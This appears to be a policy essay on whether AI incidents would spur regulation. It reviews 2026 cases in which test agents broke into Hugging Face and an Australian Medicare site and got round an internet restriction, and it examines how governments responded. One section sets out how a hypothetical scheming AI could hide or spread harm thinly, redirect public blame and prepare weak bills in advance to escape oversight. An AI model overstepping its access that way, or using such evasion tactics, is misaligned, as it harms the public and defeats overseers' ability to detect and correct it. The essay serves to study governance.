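A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people might never learn that AI was involved. A virus doesn't necessarily show how it was designed. An AI company might find the relevant conversations in its records, unless the attacker had split the work among several accounts or used a model on a private computer. The backlash would probably also be weak, because governments would want AI to help develop treatments. They might also be too busy with the pandemic to regulate AI, while AI companies carried on with their work.

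Military uses of AI are also unlikely to push governments to act, though for different reasons. The American military has been developing its Maven targeting system since 2017, and about 80,000 people now use it, but much of its work is secret and its abilities have grown gradually. Footage of an armed robot confronting a crowd would be far more shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the AI companies. Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and many people see such robots as a way to save soldiers' lives. A sudden improvement in drone software might alarm generals, but they would probably want it for their own drones.

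An attack on infrastructure could provoke a visceral reaction if it disrupted daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. But a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours drew little attention outside the security field. AI's role in such an attack may be easier to establish than its role in a pandemic. However, people already expect cyberattacks, which tend to get worse gradually, and the obvious response is to buy AI systems for defence.

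The researchers conclude that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. That is plausible if "adequate" means a halt to AI development, which is what their backlash condition is about. Reviving the bill would require less than a public turn against AI in general. Voters would only have to agree that inspectors should be able to switch off a system its owners can't explain.

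The thalidomide case also suggests that journalists can create some of the conditions for government action. The German maker had withdrawn the drug in November 1961, so specialists already knew of the harm when a newspaper story shocked Americans the following July. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a 2026 conference where Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo observed that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to regulation. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University added that society has very little tolerance for harm to children.

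### Warnings from weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most dangerous kind of AI would give no warning, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to respond. A disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the danger was bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent AI would have seen through the trick.

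Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the cabin. When an AI misbehaves, its makers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if AI goes quickly from being too weak to be dangerous to being too strong to stop. A system only somewhat better than human experts could run a serious campaign and still make mistakes. It might also have to act before it was ready, and if it were exposed, people would be warned about its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if enough politicians had prepared beforehand, they might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as officials used September 11 to justify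 invading Iraq.

Even a warning from the right kind of system might not be clear. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that an AI disaster would by default lead to "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients through the machines it controls. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

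A reader commenting on Elmore's essay quotes a related point from the writer Gwern, that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion people reach rather than a fact they observe. If an AI tries and fails to deceive somebody, one person sees a warning and another a bug that the company can easily fix. Elmore therefore wants campaigners to explain the danger before any disaster, so that people will recognise one when it comes.

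### Whether officials would act without a disaster

Another argument from 2026 is that governments may not need a disaster before they act. Politicians could wait for events such as the thalidomide scandal because their own lives were not at stake. If they understood that an AI capable of killing everyone would kill them too, they might treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because governments recognised how destructive they could be before anyone had detonated one.

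The nuclear precedent also shows the weakness of the argument, because officials who fear for their lives may fear a rival's AI more than their own. The American government understood the danger of nuclear weapons and responded by building the bomb, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on how, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

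A reader objected that most people, including officials, change their minds when something affects them emotionally rather than when they hear an abstract prediction, and thought a vivid fictional scenario might be enough to persuade them. There is some support for this. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, though he had many other reasons for signing it.

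Fear for their own lives would probably do little to make officials act in the bill case. A minister would have to believe that an AI that now funds economic research might later endanger her life, while its supporters, and perhaps the AI itself, gave her reasons to doubt it. Job losses might do more to make officials act, because voters who had lost work to AI could demand restrictions without believing that it might kill anyone. Incidents that hurt nobody, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can also draw attention to the danger.

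### How an AI might avoid or redirect outrage

A strategic AI could try to prevent the conditions that make people angry, though nobody has observed an AI doing this as part of a long plan. It is reasonable to infer that it would avoid visible harm, because provoking people would work against its aims. It might also spread harm thinly or direct anger at someone else. People have done both, but it is only conjecture that an AI would do so or that it could succeed.

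The campaign against the bill already causes little visible harm. It kills nobody and destroys no property, and its main result is that a law does not pass. Exposure of the campaign could still be a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it would be sudden and would reveal the possibility of greater harm. But there would be no group of victims to photograph or to testify before a committee.

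Harm can also be spread across so many people that no victim has much reason to complain. An AI that overcharged 50 million households by $1 a month would collect $600 million a year, but no household would lose enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Evidence can be hard to gather even when the harm is serious. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the conference in Dublin that it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to establish some of social media's harms to children. He expects the effects of private conversations with chatbots to be even harder to prove.

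Harm spread thinly across many people is hidden only from those who look at one case at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals normally has about 100 deaths a year in intensive care, and an AI adds two at each. One hospital's total varies by chance by about √100 = 10, so staff at any one hospital would not notice. Across all the hospitals, the AI has added 2,000 deaths to an expected 100,000, and chance variation is only about √100,000 = 316. The increase is more than six times that, so a statistician with the combined records would probably see it. She would still have to rule out other causes, since a bad flu season could also raise deaths by 2%. Even then, her evidence would be a graph, which is less likely than a photograph to make people protest.

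People can also direct their anger at something only loosely connected with its cause. AI Impacts records that opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and lists mad cow disease as one of the causes, although the disease had little to do with genetic modification. An AI could try to misdirect anger in this way, for example by arranging for reporters to find a foreign government's name in the consultancy's accounts. It might not have to lie, because the company's directors did fail to supervise their system, and putting them on trial might satisfy the public while another firm bought the software.

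Redirecting anger would be risky for the AI, because it would have to act while reporters and investigators were looking for it, and each step would leave more evidence. People might also become angry at AI for unrelated reasons, such as job losses, and that anger might get the bill passed anyway.

The AI might be safer if it prepared the government's response in advance. After a scandal, ministers could bring back the original bill, as happened with Kefauver's in 1962. But the policy institute could also have a milder bill ready that still gave inspectors no power to switch the system off. It might instead require companies to disclose political spending by their AI systems. The institute's economists would sincerely recommend this bill, and ministers could pass it within weeks and tell voters that they had acted.

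## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The events of the second half of 2026 were the closest test so far of how these theories about public anger apply to AI. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR also reported that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

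On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and it added a fourth in September. OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms, according to the technology site ITWeb. A database in Vienna has recorded only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. Totals like these therefore depend heavily on what companies disclose and how cases are grouped.

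### Companies pause, and ask for rules

The AI companies changed course before any government did. On 7 August OpenAI said that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its newest models' training. At the end of the month Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

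The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Later that month an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI paused again and shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The second pause didn't end development either. Researchers have since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on office work. Because a company needs nobody's permission, it can stop within days and start again whenever it likes.

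Employees and executives of the companies also called for outside limits, including in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with nearly the same title on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of development, and governments to cooperate across borders. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. ITWeb reports that more than 20 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models. The companies have an interest in the form such rules take, since a single federal law could replace stricter state laws.

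### What Washington and the states did

President Trump at first said that AI needed no new limits. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could "self-police". After a policy lunch that same day, several Republican senators said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

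Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary but leaves room for regulation later.

Investigators can demand documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry. The FTC also sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to inshe.tv, a Ukrainian site that relays the outlet Zn.ua. But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack.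 To punish anyone, investigators must also find a law that somebody broke, which may be difficult given the gap in liability for what agents do unasked.

The most developed bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, predates the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in June. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing safety. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety campaigners.

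More proposals appeared in September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require powerful systems to have a working off switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Other bills would let victims of AI hacking sue AI companies.

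The Kill Switch Act would not apply to the AI in the bill case, although it resembles the bill that the AI wants dropped. A legal campaign about jobs and a drafting error is not a catastrophic incident, and few officials would see it as an imminent catastrophic risk. A more modest proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would probably help more. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it would instruct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write standards for finding an organisation's AI agents, checking who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, reports that the standards would include logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. An auditor with such a log could see that the investment system had been paying a political consultancy.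 However, a company has to follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it.

The binding American rules on advanced models come from the states, and the main ones also predate the attack. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not have to be reported. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

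| American response | Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump rejects new limits | 14 September | 60 | None |
| White House accord | 29 September | 75 | None, since it is voluntary |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reported 21 September | 67 | None unless Congress passes it |
| FTC official confirms an investigation | 30 September | 76 | The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents |
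| Local votes on data centres | 3 November | 110 | Mostly binding, but on buildings |
| New federal law limiting advanced models | None by 4 December | More than 141 | None yet |

### The November elections

On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the new majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30 of the 50. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned for hard limits on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

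In an exit poll by NBC News, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, break this down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". Sampling error matters little here, since polls of this kind are very large. (NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of 0.6 percentage points for a poll of tens of thousands of voters by the firm SSRS.)

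The poll's wording matters more, and news reports disagree about it. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters were judging "AI and data centers". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. A voter who was worried about an electricity bill and had no opinion on AI models could have answered "crucial" to any of these versions. The poll therefore can't show how many voters were thinking about what AI systems do.

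Another NBC poll, in October, found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the Republican defeat to the economy, the same issue that had helped Trump win in 2024. Reason, which thinks data centres did matter, concedes that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving little to disagree about.

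### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also voted directly on data centre measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that, in the completed count, voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41 local measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects. Early reports gave other totals, partly because trackers disagreed about which measures to include.

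Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates by describing every successful measure as a ban or a halt to planned construction. Many apply only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. Others are much stricter. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) mentions a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and can be undone only by another public vote.

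The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigners by about 100 to 1, Mother Jones reports. The group takes a side in the dispute, but even a much smaller ratio would be relevant to the bill case, where the AI's main asset is money. The spending failed to win over voters who could see the building site and read their own electricity bills, and who knew which industry was paying for the advertisements. Voters could check much less for themselves about a technical clause on inspecting AI systems, and the AI would try to hide who was paying.

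A government's decision can fail when officials have to carry it out, as happened in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier promised to make the state the centre of AI development, announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the state shut down its automatic permit system only after this discovery. The failure could have happened without anyone intending it.

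### Whether the anger reached the models

Most of the anger about data centres can't have come from the attack on Hugging Face. National Law Review cites a Gallup poll from May, two months before the attack, in which most Americans were already concerned about data centres being built near them. Reason magazine gives electricity prices as voters' main worry. In earlier CBS News polling, people were concerned about the effect on the environment and local resources.

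Opposition to data centres may still reflect wider fears about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin quote Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, who says data centres represent people's fear of "being replaced by AI, losing their jobs". The CBS News article *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some evidence of a link. It reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters also oppose a data centre in their community. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". But respondents could have given that answer because they feared for their jobs, their children or the survival of humanity, and each of those fears calls for a different law.

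Congress has so far moved furthest on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the rules for federal permits and protect households from some of the costs of supplying data centres. The bill still faced amendments and a final vote, but none of the bills on AI models had got that far. Some newly elected members want limits on the models. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, for example, would ban superintelligence and prohibit AI systems from designing more capable successors.

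Limits on data centres could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but it is unclear by how much. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites analysts who expect some projects to move to other states. National Law Review adds that the limits may make existing data centres more valuable, since they will face fewer new competitors. Computing would cost more for a system already running in one of them, such as the AI in the bill case, but the system could otherwise carry on. I think voters restricted data centres, the part of the industry they could see, rather than the part that broke into Hugging Face.

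### What a divided government can enact

The new Congress meets in January, and bills that the old one hasn't passed will lapse. Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats, with 56 seats, will need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

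Congress probably can't impose strict limits on AI models before 2029 unless Trump signs them into law or many Republicans break with him. But committees can summon executives and demand their records, with subpoenas if necessary. Hearings can establish who ran a system and what they knew about it, though they can't shut it down. Jones Walker explains that Congress can also fund more technical staff at NIST or more enforcement at the FTC, and that the Senate can hold up Trump's nominees to agencies.

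Jones Walker thinks a divided Congress is most likely to pass a law on security standards for AI agents. Legislators who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that a hospital should know which agents are running on its network. Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, supports such controls partly because he opposes a moratorium. He said that "a pause is not a safeguard" and warned that other countries would overtake the United States if it slowed down.

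A broad federal law that overrides state AI laws has become less likely. In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte, her Republican partner, hasn't yet agreed to the changes. A version that pleases more Democrats could lose the Republican support it needs to become law.

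The majority is also divided over which committee should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help work out what went wrong after each incident and can advise Congress but has no power to compel anyone.

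By early December, some attention had shifted to a scandal that might have let advanced chips reach China. Congress held two hearings about it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, one of them private. AP reported on 4 December that several AI bills were circulating but that legislators had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. That week, a new group called Irreplaceable was launching a seven-figure campaign to halt development of the most advanced models.

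### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already had an AI law in force before the attack, so its officials could act without a new one. According to inshe.tv, the EU's AI Office began its first inspections under the AI Act on 14 October, 90 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, because agents had escaped their developers' control. In the summer of 2026, the EU had postponed some of the act's other requirements to 2027 and 2028. Italy went further, with prison sentences of up to five years when a company fails to ensure that an AI system is safe and supervised by humans.

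Britain's financial regulator is preparing rules that would give every AI agent in finance a defined identity and limits on what it may do. These rules would directly affect the trading in the bill case, though the AI there already trades openly through its company's account. China's concerns are broader. The same site reports that the Chinese government wants AI to develop without putting people out of work and is restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including agents. Export restrictions aim to keep a technology from other countries, not to control it at home.

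The site's examples include voluntary agreements, draft rules and laws about copied voices that have little to do with agents under test. Its overall account of governments rushing to pass strict laws because of the incidents is therefore too simple. The site took the examples from another outlet, so the details are less certain than they would be from official documents.

### Grading the episode as a warning shot

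The eight conditions for a warning shot give a mixed result when applied to the attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures after it.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Pass | No system is yet known to have run a long hidden strategy |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody was hurt, and there was little to photograph |
| Sudden | Pass | The attack took three days |
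| Unexpected | Uncertain | Experts had warned about such agents, and people are used to hacking |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI itself identified its agents |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Most people think AI is moving too fast, but they acted mainly against data centres |
| Response available | Uncertain | Bills existed, but no majority had settled on one |

A single failure means the episode falls short, however the uncertain grades are settled. The absence of victims seems to have affected the government response. Officials have gone to court where people say AI has harmed children. The site inshe.tv reports that eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to children from ChatGPT, and that the attorney general of Texas is suing Sam Altman personally. New York has also banned chatbots from posing as humans in conversations with children, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. By contrast,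 the site mentions only one lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, brought by an organisation called LASST.

### Fast by past standards, with few binding limits

An optimist can point out that all this took under five months. OpenAI identified the attackers in four days, two companies interrupted their own work, investigators demanded documents, and six rivals signed an accord. Congress took about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and at the same pace it would pass a law on AI agents in December 2027. Government may also have influenced the voluntary steps, since companies that expect regulation have a reason to show restraint first.

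A pessimist would compare the episode with thalidomide, which led to a new law 87 days after the drug made the front page. Eighty-seven days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the federal government had a voluntary accord and several bills. By 4 December there was still no new federal law limiting advanced models, and the main state laws on them predated the attack. Every known pause in training was a company's own decision, and the companies went on to build newer systems.

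The pessimist's reading fits the evidence better if the question is whether institutions could have stopped an AI against its makers' wishes. Officials never had to try, because the companies cooperated. The optimist is right that five months is too short to judge what Congress will do, and the new members haven't taken their seats.

The attack on Hugging Face was also an easier case than a concealed strategy would be. A break-in is a crime, and its victim has good reason to report it. OpenAI had records of tens of thousands of messages between its agents, and it told the public what the agents had done. In the bill case, nobody has reported anything, and the company has no reason to search its system's records. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also took no part in the argument that followed. They had no allies like the economists at the policy institute, and no party wanted to defend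 them.

However, a break-in at a technology company gave legislators little personal reason to hurry. They might move much faster if somebody could prove that an AI had secretly spent a year manipulating their own votes.

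## What governments would lack in speed, staff, information and independence

To prove that an AI had manipulated a vote, a government would need investigators who could act in time, understand the system, see its records and act independently of the company that runs it. Governments have a capacity gap on each of these four points, meaning a difference between what they must do to counter an AI and what they can do. Closing one gap can widen another. A ministry that recruits its experts from AI companies, for example, learns more about AI but may become less independent of those companies.

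### Speed

A government is too slow if an AI can change its methods before officials finish responding to the old ones. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

Attackers work on a much shorter timescale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, so assumptions about risk can go out of date in months. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's account, Australia's home affairs minister said this time had fallen from about two and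 a half years to 10 hours. That would be about 2,200 times faster, though the ratio must depend heavily on which flaws one counts.

Australia's response to an AI incident was quick for a government. An OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, and officials learned of it in September. They finished a review by 10 November, and Anthony Albanese has promised national AI laws "early next year" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). A law passed in March 2027 would come nine months after the break-in. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, as one second-hand account reports, agents will by then be able to finish tasks nearly six times as long as they could in June 2026.

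Legal scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two reasons why AI makes it worse than earlier technologies did. AI companies may not know what their own new models can do, and people underestimate exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, or about ninefold in a decade.

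Writing detailed rules early doesn't solve the problem, because the rules can quickly go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but the threshold would soon have been out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold.

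Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on being able to regulate later. They would let agencies update key definitions and would write some rules that take effect only after a specified trigger. They also want governments to collect information, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire experts. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

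That argument supports almost any measure, so it doesn't help a minister choose which of a hundred to fund first, and a government runs out of political support sooner than money. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to notice when the trigger has occurred. If an AI hides an ability during testing, a rule triggered by that ability won't take effect. Waiting for clear evidence is sensible with an uncertain technology, but it helps an opponent that benefits from delay.

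Winter and Bullock also decline to recommend the fastest remedy, much broader emergency powers, because a government could turn them against its critics. As an example, they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials punished the company for its position in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries. Their caution is reasonable, but it means their plan would do more to help governments decide well than to help them act quickly.

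Stock exchanges can already act at machine speed, halting trading within seconds, because regulators agreed in advance what would trigger a halt. Nothing similar exists for public debate, and in the bill case a pause would help the AI, which is trying to prevent the vote. Parliament would have bigger problems than speed for most of the year, since the campaign moves no faster than a human one. Speed would become a problem once investigators started asking questions, because the AI could change its whole approach while they waited for a court date.

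### Staff

The bodies that would have to do the investigating are small. The table gives approximate official figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small team within the standards agency NIST | About $10 million |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
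| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4,200 | $2.1 billion |
| US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 550 | $365 million |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 1,100 (planned) | $384 million (requested) |

The three American regulators at the bottom of the table have been shrinking. The SEC went from about 5,000 employees to the 4,200 its chairman reported to Congress a year later, in 2025. The CFTC lost about a fifth of its staff in a year, and the FTC planned to cut its staff from about 1,300. Most of the remaining staff deal with ordinary fraud, mergers and company accounts. Together the three agencies would have about 5,850 employees, while a campaign against the bill would have 10,000 AI copies if it used one in 30,000 of Karnofsky's hypothetical AI workforce.

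Headcount is a poor measure of what an agency can achieve, because one investigator with a subpoena can learn things that a large staff without one can't. The UK institute has shown that a small team can find important problems, such as the agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. But it tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. The FTC has such powers but far fewer specialists in advanced AI.

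Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring those specialists. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but just one would exceed the UK institute's annual budget. Winter and Bullock add that American government hiring is slow and outdated, and that Brussels faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of recruits. They note that Britain gives its institute about ten times what the United States gives CAISI, and think even Britain spends far too little.

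One proposal is to raise government salaries and create a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The corps might work well after a break-in at a power company, when everybody wants the same outcome, but its members would have a conflict of interest if the emergency involved their own employer. A regulator could require them to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving their former colleagues. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so those rules might exclude the people who know most about the system in question.

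More staff would also help less as the AI became more capable. Twenty good engineers could probably work out what a system somewhat better than human experts had been doing, but adding engineers would not help if nobody could follow what the AI was doing.

### Information: the Medicare breach

Even a well-staffed agency can't investigate something it hasn't heard about. A company may know, or be able to find out, what its AI has done when the government can't. The best-documented example of this information gap is the break-in that Australia was reviewing.

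Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health institute, it turned to a public statistics site for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the site's server without logging in. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

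Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't report the breach, though he may not have known of it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked that inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard.

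| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor the government notices | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told the government | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| The news travels within the government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows but the public doesn't | 19 to 23 September | 4 |

The first two rows make up the 84 days that Albanese complained about (83 if both dates are in Australian time). He was angriest about the 30 days, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the longest delay came before anyone knew there was anything to report, so even if a law had required OpenAI to tell the government within 24 hours of discovery, the government would have heard 55 days after the break-in.

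Better monitoring later shortened both delays. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that he said this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. The account comes from the company whose conduct was in question, and the alarm covers only behaviour that someone thought to define as unexpected.

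Australia wasn't unusual in being told late. According to Mynavi News, Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. The Australian government's own defences did no better than OpenAI's. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese asked investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

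### What a duty to report would catch

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies will have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as advising the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, and notes that the government didn't publish the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review created no new duty and set no start date. Until parliament passes a law, companies decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie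 zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines that other places already have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Scheme | Time allowed for a report |
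|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise normally 15 days |
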